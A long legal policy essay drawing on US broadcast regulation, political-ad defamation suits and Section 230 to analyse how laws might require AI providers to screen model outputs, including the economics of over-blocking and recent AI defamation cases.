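# What Broadcasters' Content Duties Teach About Requiring AI Providers to Screen Outputs

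## How broadcasting was regulated and what screening AI outputs means

Radio and television stations in the United States broadcast under federal licences, which for almost a century have carried duties about what goes on the air. A station is responsible for some of what it broadcasts, but it may not edit a candidate's campaign ad, even if the ad is defamatory. Between 1949 and 1987 it also had to air contrasting views on controversial issues. Legislators who want AI companies to check what their systems produce face similar choices, because they too would be telling private companies to police speech that passes through their equipment. The history of broadcasting shows how such duties have worked in practice over decades.

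### Why stations needed a licence

Under the Radio Act of 1912, the Secretary of Commerce had no power to refuse a radio licence to a citizen who asked for one. This did no harm while few people wanted to transmit, but by the 1920s stations were interfering with each other's signals, and the Secretary, Herbert Hoover, could not stop them. *The Public Interest Standard in Television Broadcasting*, by the Advisory Committee on Public Interest Obligations of Digital Broadcasters, describes the argument that followed. Politicians, educators, labour activists and religious groups feared that licensed owners would shut them out. They wanted Congress to make stations common carriers, which must sell their service to anyone who pays, as telephone companies do. Station owners wanted to choose their own programmes.

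The Radio Act of 1927 was a compromise: station owners avoided common-carrier status, but in return they had to operate in the "public interest, convenience and necessity". Congress kept this arrangement in the Communications Act of 1934, which created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and still governs broadcasting. Under Section 301 in the United States Code, *License for radio communication or transmission of energy*, a licence lets its holder (the licensee) use a channel for a limited period but not own it. In July 2026, the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, described the bargain in much the same way, as free access to airwaves worth billions in exchange for service to the public (Noveck, 2026, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*).

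Congress never defined the public interest. In 1929 the Federal Radio Commission, the FCC's predecessor, asked for a "well-rounded" schedule of music, religion, education, news and weather. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that the public interest standard was not unconstitutionally vague. In 1960 the FCC listed fourteen elements, including farm programmes and sport, but said the list was not a fixed formula. During the 1980s it decided that competition would mostly ensure that broadcasters served the public interest, and it made licence renewal nearly automatic.

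In practice, the content duty on US broadcasters is modest. According to the FCC's manual for viewers and listeners, *The Public and Broadcasting* (2019), a station must identify its community's problems, address them in its programmes, and publish a quarterly list of the programmes that did so. Licences last up to eight years. At renewal, the FCC considers whether the station has served the public interest, whether it has committed serious violations, and whether its lesser violations form a pattern of abuse. The FCC licenses individual stations, not the networks that supply them, so the duty falls on the last company before the audience, even when someone else made the programme.

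### The ban on censorship by the regulator

Section 326 of the 1934 Act (*Censorship*, United States Code, 2022) denies the FCC "the power of censorship" over what stations transmit and bars it from making any rule that interferes with free speech by radio. The 1927 Act contained a similar ban. Both bans were hard to reconcile with the public interest standard, which required the commission to judge a station's programmes when deciding whether to renew its licence.

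Early courts avoided the difficulty by reading "censorship" narrowly. *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest* (Samples and Matzko, 2020) describes how John Brinkley used his Kansas station to sell patent medicines and goat-gland operations for infertility. The Federal Radio Commission refused to renew his licence because of those broadcasts. The court of appeals held that this was not censorship, because the commission had acted on past conduct and had not stopped any broadcast in advance. The Los Angeles preacher Bob Shuler lost his station on the same reasoning. His broadcasts had forced out a corrupt district attorney and made him many enemies, and the commission refused to renew his licence even though its own examiner had recommended renewal.

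So a regulator that could not cut one sentence from a programme could close the station over that sentence when its licence expired. Samples and Matzko oppose extending the public interest standard to the internet, and they chose cases that count against it. The Advisory Committee describes less interference, saying that regulators pushed some "propaganda stations" off the air but otherwise did little to programming in the 1930s and 1940s. Even a rarely used power can still do harm, though. A ban on censorship protects a company poorly if an official can later use an undefined standard to withdraw its permission to operate.

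That problem has returned. In April 2026 the FCC opened an early review of the licences of eight stations owned by ABC. The agency cited the company's diversity practices, as Noveck reported, while ABC called the review retaliation for programmes the administration dislikes. *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026) reports that an appeals court has since issued an injunction against the review. *Carr Defends Severs as Gomez Seeks Hard Limits on FCC* (Coats, 2026) reports that FCC commissioner Anna Gomez called in November for a defined public interest standard.

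### Four groups of broadcast content

What a station airs, or once aired, falls into four groups, according to how much say the law left the station.

Stations were responsible for some of the content they aired, including hoaxes. A station breaks the FCC's rules if it broadcasts false information about a crime or catastrophe, knows the information is false, could foresee substantial public harm, and directly causes that harm.

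Under Section 315(a) of *Candidates for public office*, in the United States Code, a station has "no power of censorship" over the material when a legally qualified candidate uses the station, so it cannot edit what the candidate broadcasts.

Stations had to balance a third group of content. Under the fairness doctrine, an FCC policy, a station whose management broadcast an editorial on a controversial public issue had to offer time to an opposing view. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Freedom, Broadcasting, and the Public Interest*, which argues for less regulation of broadcast news, recounts the doctrine's history.

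The station was free to choose everything else it aired, such as which comedy to run on a Tuesday night. The FCC's manual treats this freedom as the starting point and the other groups as exceptions. A station may also pick its news stories, but it may not deliberately falsify them.

AI bills tend to focus on the first group, the things a company must stop. If a rule lists only those, the company has to guess what it must let through and where its own judgement is final.

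### How an AI answer comes about

A station manager can watch a recorded programme before it airs, but an AI answer does not exist until a user asks for it, so nobody can read it before then.

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, is a very large set of numbers called weights. Its developer sets the weights by training the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, adjusting them slightly after each error. Further training rewards the kinds of answers the developer prefers, including refusals of harmful requests. When a user sends a request, the model computes a probability for every fragment that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same request can produce different answers.

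Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. The company that developed the model and offers it to others is the provider. The pharmacy is the deployer, a business that builds the provider's model into its own product. It may add standing instructions, such as to discuss only medicines. The user is whoever types questions into the chatbot. One company can be both provider and deployer, as when a developer runs its own chatbot.

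A drafter has to define these words carefully because the roles can shift. Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, one firm can replace another as the provider of a particular AI system. The first firm must still give the new provider information, technical access and cooperation, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act puts its most demanding duties against misuse further up the supply chain, on providers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk. American broadcasting law instead put the duty on the station that broadcast to the audience and left the network unlicensed.

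### The two points at which a company can screen

In pre-deployment screening, testers send the model a large set of requests before release, such as several hundred phrasings of a question about the lethal dose of a sleeping pill. They count the harmful answers, and the provider retrains or withholds the model if there are too many. The test covers only a sample of possible requests, and users will phrase things in ways that no tester tried. A pass therefore means that harmful answers were rare on the test, but it does not guarantee that any particular later answer will be safe.

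Runtime screening checks requests, draft answers or both while people use the system. A filter, often a second and smaller model, does the checking and can block or alter what the user gets. Unlike a test done in advance, it works on the actual words, but it has to decide quickly and with little context. If someone asks the pharmacy's chatbot how many sleeping pills would kill an adult, the filter cannot tell a nurse from a person in danger. It may turn the nurse away, which is over-blocking (refusing something lawful and harmless), or give the number to the person in danger, which is a missed harm.

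Refusal training belongs partly to each category, because the provider builds it in before release and it takes effect in use. Providers of both open-weight models (which anyone can download) and closed ones train their models this way, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). Closed providers have more technical safeguards to choose from, because requests to a closed model run through machines that the provider or its partners control, while someone who has downloaded a model can run it without the filter. A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but removing just 3% of the weights can be enough to disable it, and as of the 2024 paper, no known method prevented misuse in every case. Stealing a closed model's weights has much the same effect as downloading an open model, which is one reason the EU requires providers of the highest-risk models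 to protect the weights.

A runtime duty is therefore enforceable only where the law can reach a company that operates the system. Safeguards for a downloadable model depend almost entirely on what the provider does before release.

### When a gatekeeper duty makes sense

A gatekeeper duty is a legal duty on an intermediary to prevent harm that others would cause through its service. The standard account is Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986). He had in mind people such as a fraudulent client's accountants and lawyers, who can disrupt the fraud by withholding their cooperation, even though they neither commit it nor take the main profit from it.

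Such a duty puts a cost on someone other than the main wrongdoer, so it needs a justification. Kraakman set four conditions, which Zittrain (2006) quotes in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*:

1. Direct penalties fail. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable punishment deters the people who commit it. Anonymous users are hard to punish. A company that buys advertising under its own name is much easier.
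2. The gatekeeper lacks enough reason of its own to act. If customers and reputation already push it to screen, a legal duty adds expense and little else.
3. The gatekeeper can stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever else the market offers. The condition fails if a person turned away at one gate can walk through the next.
4. The law can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

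The AI evidence on the second condition is mixed. Providers train their models to refuse some requests, even though they have no broadcast-style licence to lose. But *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* also reports that providers had no safeguards against some of the conduct their own terms of service forbid.

The third separates the two industries most. In 1934 a speaker whom every local station refused could not lawfully go on air, because transmitting without a licence was illegal. Stations lost some of that control as other outlets grew outside the FCC's content rules. By August 2025 broadcast stations had 19.1% of American television viewing and streaming had 46.4%, according to Nielsen figures that the Competitive Enterprise Institute cites. AI providers start with less control, since a user whose request a closed model refuses may be able to download an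 open model.

Some kinds of content are much harder to detect than others. Zittrain doubts that online services should have had to screen for defamation, because they would have had to judge whether their users' statements were true. Instructions for making a nerve agent are easier to filter than false statements about a mayor.

Kraakman also considered harm to innocent third parties, but Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objects that his approach focuses on the misconduct of the people being policed and pays little attention to their rights, including free expression. Those rights matter more for speech than for accounting, because a user who is wrongly refused loses information and may never learn that the refusal was a mistake. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance,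 raises a different objection in the context of corporate fraud. It argues that a gatekeeper's duty is worth having only if, added to the wrongdoers' own liability, it deters misconduct at lower cost than the alternatives. This is hard to show, especially when the new duty is added to existing ones.

The theory also covers only part of what people want AI rules to do. It fits cases where a user seeks help with a crime, but it fits badly when a model answers an innocent question by inventing a criminal record for a real person, because the user has done nothing wrong. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would shield participating developers from tort claims over users' misuse of a model but keep them liable for harm from their own use of it. The invented criminal record fits neither category, so a drafter has to specify how the rules treat it.

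### The decisions a drafter must take

The later sections apply Kraakman's tests to these decisions, which come in roughly this order:

1. Which content the provider or deployer must answer for, given what existing law already covers.
2. Which content it may not block.
3. Whether it must give balanced answers on controversial issues, or be politically neutral.
4. When it must check: before release, during use, or after a complaint.
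5. How much missed harm and how much over-blocking the rule will tolerate.
6. Who enforces the duty, and with what sanction.
7. Whether the result would survive a challenge under free speech law.

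## Deciding which content the gatekeeper answers for: the liability of stations

Any rule that requires screening has to specify the content a company is liable for. Stations are liable for defamation, a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, even when somebody else wrote it and paid for the airtime. When the target of a political ad wants it taken down before election day, the station has a few days to decide whom to believe.

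### Why a station answers for an ad it did not write

Under the old law of libel, anyone who repeated a defamatory statement was liable as if they had made it. Section 315 barred radio stations from censoring candidates, so stations could argue that they were not at fault for candidates' defamatory statements. In *Felix v. Westinghouse Radio Stations* (1950), a federal appeals court limited that defense to candidates' own broadcasts. The stations in that case had aired campaign speeches by a supporter named Meade. The court held that Section 315 did not cover supporters, so the stations had been free to censor him and could not claim to be blameless. The campaign organization Donald J. Trump for President still relied on this passage of the opinion in its *Plaintiff's Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2020).

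A station can therefore be liable only for ads it has the power to refuse. It cannot refuse a candidate's ad over its content, so it is immune from liability for that content. It can refuse a third-party ad, such as one from a party or a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with a candidate), so it can be liable for what that ad contains.

Applying the same reasoning to AI providers would stretch the principle. It would make a provider answerable for everything its model produces, since a provider is generally free to turn down any request. But a station that can refuse a speech can also ask for the script, while a provider can only check the output as it appears, like a station with a second or two to decide.

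### How a warning changes the station's position

The Supreme Court set the standard for defamation suits by public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a case about an ad. Civil rights supporters had bought a page in *The New York Times*, some details were wrong, and an Alabama jury awarded a local official $500,000. The Court threw out the award and held that a public official must prove "actual malice". The term means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and it has nothing to do with spite. The newspaper had not checked the ad against articles in its own files that contradicted it, but the Court treated this as negligence at most. Later cases extended the standard to other public figures, and it covers political candidates.

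The test depends on what the publisher actually thought. *Memorandum in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Complaint with Prejudice* (2020), filed by the Wisconsin station Northland Television, explains that failing to investigate does not meet it, even where a prudent person would have investigated. The plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the publisher had serious doubts and published anyway.

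A station usually has no view about whether an ad is true when it sells the airtime, but a lawyer for the ad's target may later write to say it is false. Broadcast Law Blog, which covers the law for stations, advises that a station that receives such a letter has to look into the claim. If it ignores the letter and keeps running an ad that is in fact false and defamatory, it may be liable. Northland's lawyers gave such letters less weight. They quoted the Supreme Court's remark that the press "need not accept denials, however vehement", and a lower court's warning that otherwise nobody could safely publish a disputed fact.

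These positions are closer than they seem. A station learns little from a bare denial, because most people deny the claims in attack ads about them. But if the letter encloses the unedited recording, the station can compare it with the ad in five minutes, and if the two plainly conflict, the station will struggle to claim that it had no doubts. Refusing to look may not protect the station, since the Supreme Court has treated deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice.

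Courts have disagreed about how far a subject's denial helps show actual malice. Congressman Devin Nunes sued over a magazine article about his family's farm, and its author later tweeted a link to it. An appeals court found no actual malice in the original article but let the claim over the tweet proceed, because by then Nunes had sued and denied the allegation. Broadcast Law Blog's *Trump Verdict Raises Concerns About A Nasty Election Campaign Getting Nastier* appears on a page of posts that treat the Nunes ruling as a signal to stations. In April 2026, a federal judge dismissed President Trump's suit over an article about a letter bearing his name, but let him amend his complaint. According to a later motion by The Wall Street Journal (2026), the judge noted that the article had told readers that Trump called the letter a fake.

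An AI answer could protect its provider by including the denial of the person it accuses, but a station does not have that option because an attack ad never includes its target's denial. But most people a chatbot might invent a criminal record for are not public figures. In most states, a private person suing for defamation has to prove only carelessness, so a provider should not assume it would have the protection stations have against politicians.

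### What a station does with a demand letter

Lawyers who advise stations describe the usual procedure, chiefly in Broadcast Law Blog and Davis Wright Tremaine's *What to Do With Cease and Desist Letters About Political Ads* (2010).

1. **Check who bought the ad.** If it was a candidate or the candidate's authorised committee, the station has to leave the ad alone. A candidate's face on screen does not settle the matter, because an attack ad that shows its target is not that target's "use" of the station.
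2. **Ask the sponsor for documentation.** The station forwards the letter and asks for proof of the disputed claim. Davis Wright Tremaine regards this as the safest course, because it is evidence that the station did not act recklessly.
3. **Compare the documentation with the claim.** A footnote to a real newspaper article is no use if the article says something milder than the ad. The kind of claim matters too. "Voted against school funding" is unlikely to be defamatory even if it is wrong, whereas "took bribes" may well be.
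4. **Take legal advice.** Some letters sound worse than they are. Many cite a 1961 FCC ruling on deceptive advertising that concerned commercial ads, and the FCC does not check the truth of political ones.
5. **Keep the ad, pull it, or ask for a new version.** If the ad alleges a crime or immoral conduct, Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that the station consider taking it off the air until the proof arrives.

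A dispute in the 2024 Wisconsin Senate race shows how quickly these disputes move. On June 13, a group called WinSenate began airing an ad saying that Republican Eric Hovde had "rigged the system" to collect $30 million in government subsidies and loans and was sheltering his wealth in "shady tax havens". The next day, according to the state's public radio network, WPR, his lawyers told stations to remove the ad "in accordance with your obligations and duties as an FCC licensee". WinSenate responded on June 17 with news reports that it said supported the ad, and Hovde's lawyers wrote again on June 18. The stations kept the ad, and in August Hovde sued WinSenate and seven broadcasters.

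In *Decision and Order*, Judge Zuidmulder (2025) dismissed the case the following February, more than three months after the election. He held that "rigged" was an unflattering opinion about subsidies that Hovde did receive, and that tax havens are legal. He was at first inclined to let the case continue, but he worried about chilling political speech. Because he found nothing defamatory in the ad, he did not have to decide whether the letters had given the stations enough warning.

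### The edited clips in Wisconsin and Utah

Hovde was complaining about words that somebody else had chosen to describe him. The two better-known suits concern the candidates' own voices.

In March 2020 the super PAC Priorities USA Action bought time on WJFW, a small station in Rhinelander, Wisconsin. Its ad played clips of President Trump talking about the coronavirus over a graph of rising cases. It opened with his voice saying "The coronavirus, this is their new hoax," a sentence spliced together from two separate remarks. Trump's campaign said "hoax" referred to the Democrats' criticism of his response, and several fact-checkers had already said the same about an earlier ad with the same splice.

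WJFW first aired the ad on March 24. The campaign wrote to the station the next day, enclosing the fact-checks, and the general manager replied within three hours that the station was "consulting with legal". By the campaign's count, the station then ran the ad 36 more times, including ten on the day before the state's primary. The Jerusalem Post reported that the campaign had sent letters to stations in five states suggesting that the ad could put their licences at risk. Ajit Pai, then the FCC's chairman, responded that the government should not investigate stations over their programming except in very narrow circumstances.

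On April 13 the campaign sued only WJFW. The station's owner, who had three stations, told Talking Points Memo that he had no idea why the campaign had picked "my little station". In Urban Milwaukee's *Trump Suit Threatens the Press*, his lawyer called the suit a "warning shot" to broadcasters. The super PAC joined the case in June, according to Law360's *Trump Camp Drops Defamation Suit Over Virus 'Hoax' Ad*.

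WJFW argued that Trump's campaign committee was the wrong plaintiff because the ad was about Trump. It also argued that the ad expressed an opinion about his leadership, and that it was substantially true because he had played down the virus at the rally immediately after the "hoax" remark. Finally, it denied actual malice, arguing that a publisher may choose one rational reading of an ambiguous remark.

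No court ruled on any of this. WPR's *Trump Campaign Lawsuit Against Northwoods TV Station Dismissed* (2020) reports that the parties agreed to end the case after Trump lost the election, and the campaign may not refile it. The agreement, which Schuldt quotes, also bars other claims against the station and the super PAC over 2020 election advertising. The campaign's attempt to suppress the ad partly backfired, because Priorities USA bought more airtime for it in Arizona after the first letters went out.

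The Utah case began in September 2022, when Club for Growth Action, a conservative super PAC, ran an ad against Evan McMullin, an independent candidate for the Senate. In the ad, he appears to say "The Republican base is racist" and then "these bigots". He had actually said on CNN in 2017, after a deadly white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, that not all Republicans were racist, "but there is an element of the Republican base that is racist" (*Evan McMullin scores a win in Club for Growth ad lawsuit*, The Salt Lake Tribune, 2022). He used "bigots" to refer to white supremacists and similar groups.

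McMullin's campaign complained to the stations. KSL reported that it had pulled the ad and then run a modified version from the sponsor, which McMullin's team still thought inaccurate but less open to legal action. McMullin did not sue KSL, but he sued the super PAC and three stations that had kept running the original. He asked for damages and, according to Courthouse News' *US Senate candidate Evan McMullin sues conservative super PAC for defamation*, a permanent ban on "disparaging statements" about him in any medium, which no station could guarantee. In its answer to the complaint, Club for Growth Action (2022) argued that the ad was substantially true and an opinion, that McMullin could not prove actual malice, and that he had called the party racist many times before.

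The super PAC wanted the court to handle the claims against the stations separately, and predicted that the stations would "almost certainly succeed" in getting those claims dismissed. On November 3 the judge refused to separate them for the time being, Courthouse News (2022) reported. When Utah voted five days later, the stations were still in the case and the court had not ruled on whether they were liable.

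In both cases, anyone with the original footage could have found the edit in minutes, but lawyers wrote dozens of pages about whether it changed the meaning. Software that detects splices would have flagged both ads, along with most other political ads, and the station would still have had to decide which ones misled people.

Defending a suit is expensive even when the station wins. ProPublica (2020) reported an estimate that getting a suit like the one against WJFW dismissed costs $100,000 to $250,000. Wisconsin, unlike many states, had no law making the plaintiff pay if the court found the suit frivolous. Insurance helps, but the station still pays the deductible and higher premiums. A law professor who told WPR he was "quite certain" WJFW would win also expected the station to absorb its costs. If a rule lets injured people sue any gatekeeper, they can sometimes choose the one least able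 to afford a lawyer.

During the 2026 campaign, the Nevada Broadcasters Association's *AI in Political Attack Ads* described an ad in which a convincing AI likeness of the Senate candidate James Talarico read what were apparently his own old tweets and added approving remarks. More than 30 states now have rules on AI in political ads, and they differ on who is responsible. Some require only the ad's creator to label it. Others extend the duty to a station that distributes the ad, often only if the station knew what it was airing. New York makes some or all of its exemptions depend on whether the company has told advertisers to follow the state's AI rules. Most of these states exempt stations for candidate ads they cannot refuse. In a state without that exemption, a station could be penalized for an ad that federal law requires it to carry. Before adding a new duty, a drafter should check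 that it would not penalize something an existing duty requires.

### The right to refuse a programme

If a station is to answer for what it airs, its suppliers must not be able to stop it from refusing programmes. The FCC dealt with this in 1941, when the radio networks' contracts left affiliates (independently owned stations that carry a network's programmes) little room to refuse. Under the right-to-reject rule, a station may not have a network contract that stops it from refusing a programme it reasonably believes to be "unsatisfactory or unsuitable or contrary to the public interest", or from substituting something it considers more important locally or nationally. The Supreme Court upheld the network rules in 1943, and the television version is still in force.

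A station's right to refuse network programs is limited, because a network can decline to renew an affiliate that refuses too often. The right can also give officials another company to pressure. In September 2025, two large owners of ABC stations, Nexstar and Sinclair, dropped *Jimmy Kimmel Live!* after FCC Chairman Carr publicly attacked one of Kimmel's monologues and urged stations to push back. Both owners restored the show later that month.

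The pharmacy chain with a chatbot is in some ways better placed than an affiliate station. It can add its own filter, limit the chatbot to questions about medicines, change suppliers or switch the chatbot off. But an affiliate can ask to see a recorded episode and decline to air it, while the pharmacy can't preview the chatbot's answers. The provider may also replace the model with a new version that behaves differently.

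A right to reject would therefore have to include more for AI than it did for radio. A clause requiring providers to let deployers block answers is easy to write, and few providers would mind it. The pharmacy would benefit more from advance notice of a new version, time to test it, and the option of staying on the old one in the meantime. It would also need records of what the chatbot had told customers. The *Felix* stations lost because they could have refused the broadcast, so if the law denies deployers these things, it should put less of the liability on them.

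### How far a station has to investigate its customers

Stations must also tell the audience who paid for a broadcast. Section 317 of the Communications Act requires them to use "reasonable diligence" to find this out from their own employees and the people they deal with directly.

The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia relied on that wording in *Loveday v. FCC* (1983). Stations had run ads from a committee opposing a California smoking measure, and critics said the tobacco companies financing the committee were the real sponsors. The court held that the stations could accept the committee's plausible assurances and did not have to investigate for themselves.

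In 2021 the FCC adopted a stricter rule because it was concerned that foreign governments were reaching American audiences by leasing airtime through middlemen. The rule required stations to ask anyone leasing time whether they were acting for a foreign government, then check the answer against the Justice Department's register of foreign agents and the FCC's own reports on foreign media outlets.

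The stations' trade association challenged the database search, and in *National Association of Broadcasters v. FCC* (2022) the same court struck it down. The statute requires stations to get information from employees and from people they deal with, and a federal database is neither. Congress had required stations to ask questions, and the FCC could not also require them to check the answers elsewhere. The court did not hold that searching was too burdensome or that it violated free speech. In 2024 the FCC tried again, letting a station rely on a certification from the customer or on screenshots of the customer's own searches.

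Looking up a name in two databases is about as easy and clear as a screening duty can be, but the requirement still failed because the statute did not provide for it. An AI bill that requires a provider to take "reasonable steps" to learn how deployers use its model is likely to lead to the same dispute. If the legislature wants providers to check customers against a list, it should name the list in the statute. If it only wants providers to ask deployers about their use, it should say whether providers may believe a plausible answer.

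### Why liability can lead to over-blocking

A company that is liable for content compares what it earns by carrying that content with what it might lose. The round numbers in the calculation below are illustrative.

Suppose an ad is worth $20,000 to a station, and losing a lawsuit over it would cost $3 million. Running the ad is profitable on average only if the chance of losing a lawsuit is below about 0.7% ($20,000 divided by $3 million). A station that cares only about money will therefore drop the ad even if it is 99% sure that it won't lose a lawsuit.

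Now suppose an AI answer earns the provider one cent and could cost it $1 million. The break-even chance of that loss falls to one in 100 million, however many answers the provider gives. With a billion such answers a day, it would earn $10 million and expect ten losses, which would also total $10 million.

| Illustrative case | Gain from carrying it | Possible loss | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
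| Ad; station loses the suit | $20,000 | $3 million | about 0.7% |
| Ad; station wins but pays $250,000 in legal fees | $20,000 | $250,000 | 8% |
| AI answer | 1 cent | $1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| AI answer; refusing would also lose 20 cents of future business | 21 cents | $1 million | about 1 in 4.8 million |

The company bears the whole loss but collects only a small part of the benefit, so it blocks too many answers. Suppose a nurse would value an answer about a dangerous dose at $5, and the provider would earn one cent from giving it. If the answer goes to the wrong person, it does $1 million of harm, and the provider must pay for all of it. Ignoring the provider's cent, the answer is worth giving until the risk of that harm reaches one in 200,000. The provider stops answering at one in 100 million. Between those two levels of risk, it blocks answers that people would have been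 better off having.

Stations are less cautious than the arithmetic might suggest. WJFW kept its ad on the air after a detailed warning, as did three stations in Utah and the seven that Hovde sued. Perhaps they put their chance of losing below 0.7%, which would have been reasonable, since a campaign finance lawyer told WPR that suits over false campaign ads almost always fail. But these cases are a skewed sample, because a station that drops an ad is rarely sued over it and the decision usually goes unreported. Court records therefore cannot show how many accurate ads stations dropped after receiving a threatening letter.

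Competition pushes against blocking, because a user who gets too many refusals can take the whole subscription elsewhere. The last row of the table shows how much even 20 cents of lost business changes the result. The effect of reputation is less predictable. Needless refusals annoy customers, but one terrible answer can make the news, and a provider that fears bad press may block more than its lawyers ask for.

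Insurance also gives a station less reason for caution. If a policy covers everything above a $50,000 deductible, the station's break-even chance on the $20,000 ad rises from 0.7% to 40%. But premiums rise after claims, and an insurer that covers an AI provider may require stricter filters, which restores the caution.

The model also assumes that the provider knows the odds, but nobody can tell whether a particular answer carries a risk of one in 100 million or one in ten million. A provider would have to set a rule for a whole topic, and if the rare loss is large enough, refusing the topic is cheapest.

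The legal standard probably matters more than any of these. Under the actual malice standard, a station's risk stays close to zero until it receives a credible warning letter, so it can sell airtime without investigating every claim, and the sums above matter only after the letter arrives. If a provider were liable for every harmful answer, even without warning, those sums would apply to all billion answers every day.

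## Listing what AI providers already answer for

Americans can already sue an AI company over what its chatbot tells people, and several governments require such companies to keep particular content out of their products. A drafter needs to know what these rules cover before adding another. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields websites from the kind of liability that stations bear for third-party ads. The first difficulty is that courts have not settled whether it also shields a company whose software writes the words.

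### What Section 230 protects

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. To adapt an example from the magazine Reason, if a man defames his neighbour on Facebook, he is responsible and Meta is not. A station can therefore be liable for a false accusation in an ad it broadcasts but not for the same accusation in a reader's comment on its website, even if a lawyer has written to complain about both.

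Congress passed the section partly to encourage screening. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's post because Prodigy screened its message boards for offensive material. CompuServe, which did not screen, had won a similar case in 1991. Together, the two rulings gave companies a good reason to stop screening. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court read the new liability shield broadly. Houston Harbaugh's *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters* quotes the court's reasoning that Congress had wanted to remove disincentives to building filters.

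Section 230 protects companies only for information that other people provide. A company responsible "in whole or in part" for creating something counts as a provider of it and loses protection. Users write the posts that Facebook hosts, but they write only the questions that a chatbot answers.

### Whether the shield covers text a model composes

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) published an early full analysis, *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* ChatGPT 3.5 had said that Lemley, a law professor, was found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. He has written about trade secrets but never stolen any, and the model may have connected his name with the subject. If no website had made the accusation, a court would have nobody else to attribute it to.

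Henderson and colleagues examined several designs and argued that the answer depends on how a system works. A system that only quotes web pages resembles a search engine, since the quoted sites supply the words. One that summarizes the pages it finds supplies its own wording, and can add a crime that none of the pages mention. A developer has even more influence if it trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, as in refusal training. This complicates efforts to encourage screening, because the more a company shapes its model's answers, the easier it may be to call the company a co-author.

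Eugene Volokh, a law professor, argued on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, that Section 230 probably does not protect AI companies, because they are at least partly responsible for creating the text their models produce. The law firm Crowell & Moring has argued the opposite, relying partly on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court described Twitter's recommendation algorithm as passive and indifferent to content. The comparison looks weak because *Taamneh* was about aiding terrorism, not Section 230, and Twitter's users had created everything the algorithm recommended.

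Two suits against Meta have tested the point more directly. Both concerned scam ads on Facebook for Chinese penny stocks, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog. In *Bouck*, the court rejected the Section 230 defense in March 2026 because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the wording of the ads. In *Suddeth*, the court accepted the defense because the plaintiffs had complained about how Facebook's algorithm spread the ads. The *Bouck* plaintiffs later lost on the ground that federal securities law displaced their claims. *Bouck* is also a weak precedent. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, point out that the court assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and made no finding about what the AI had written.

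In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states made Section 230 less useful even where it applies, by holding that it is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt, a site that generally defends Section 230, objected that companies had valued the law mainly because it ended weak cases early. The objection has some merit, since a suit like the one against WJFW is expensive to defend.

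Germany has no Section 230, but a Munich court has ruled on the underlying question of whose content an AI summary is. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, had tied two publishers to scams, apparently by confusing them with other companies. The linked sources contained no such claim. According to Techdirt, the court treated the summary as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction.

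Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, had not raised Section 230 as a defense in a suit over a teenager's death. The statute's text favours Volokh's reading, and a drafter should assume that Section 230 does not cover what a model composes. Congress could remove the doubt in one sentence, as a 2023 bill from Senator Josh Hawley would have done.

A state legislature has less freedom, because Section 230 overrides conflicting state law. Two cases involving Elon Musk's companies show where that limit may fall. A federal judge held that California could not make platforms such as X take down election deepfakes posted by users, as the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* reports. But three Tennessee teenagers are suing Musk's AI company, xAI, alleging that its chatbot Grok turned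 photos of them into sexual images. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, says the case could test Section 230. The same picture could be xAI's own content when Grok makes it and a user's content when it appears on X. A state bill should therefore put the duty not to make something and the duty to take it down in separate clauses, so that a court can strike out the takedown duty and leave the other in force.

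### What the defamation cases have decided

Without Section 230, providers have to defend themselves under ordinary defamation law, and so far they have done fairly well. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Riehl soon established that this was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for the company without a trial.

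The court held that nobody in Riehl's position would have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, it also treated OpenAI's efforts to reduce invented answers as evidence that the company had not been careless. OpenAI got credit for these general efforts because no one there had seen the answer, whereas a station that has doubts about a particular ad gets no credit for being careful in general.

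*Walters* may not protect a provider whose users are more trusting. Quinn Emanuel lists three harder situations: users who do not know that chatbots invent things, false statements that reach millions of people, and companies that ignore repeated warnings. The Munich case resembled the last, since the publishers had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter and Google had not responded adequately.

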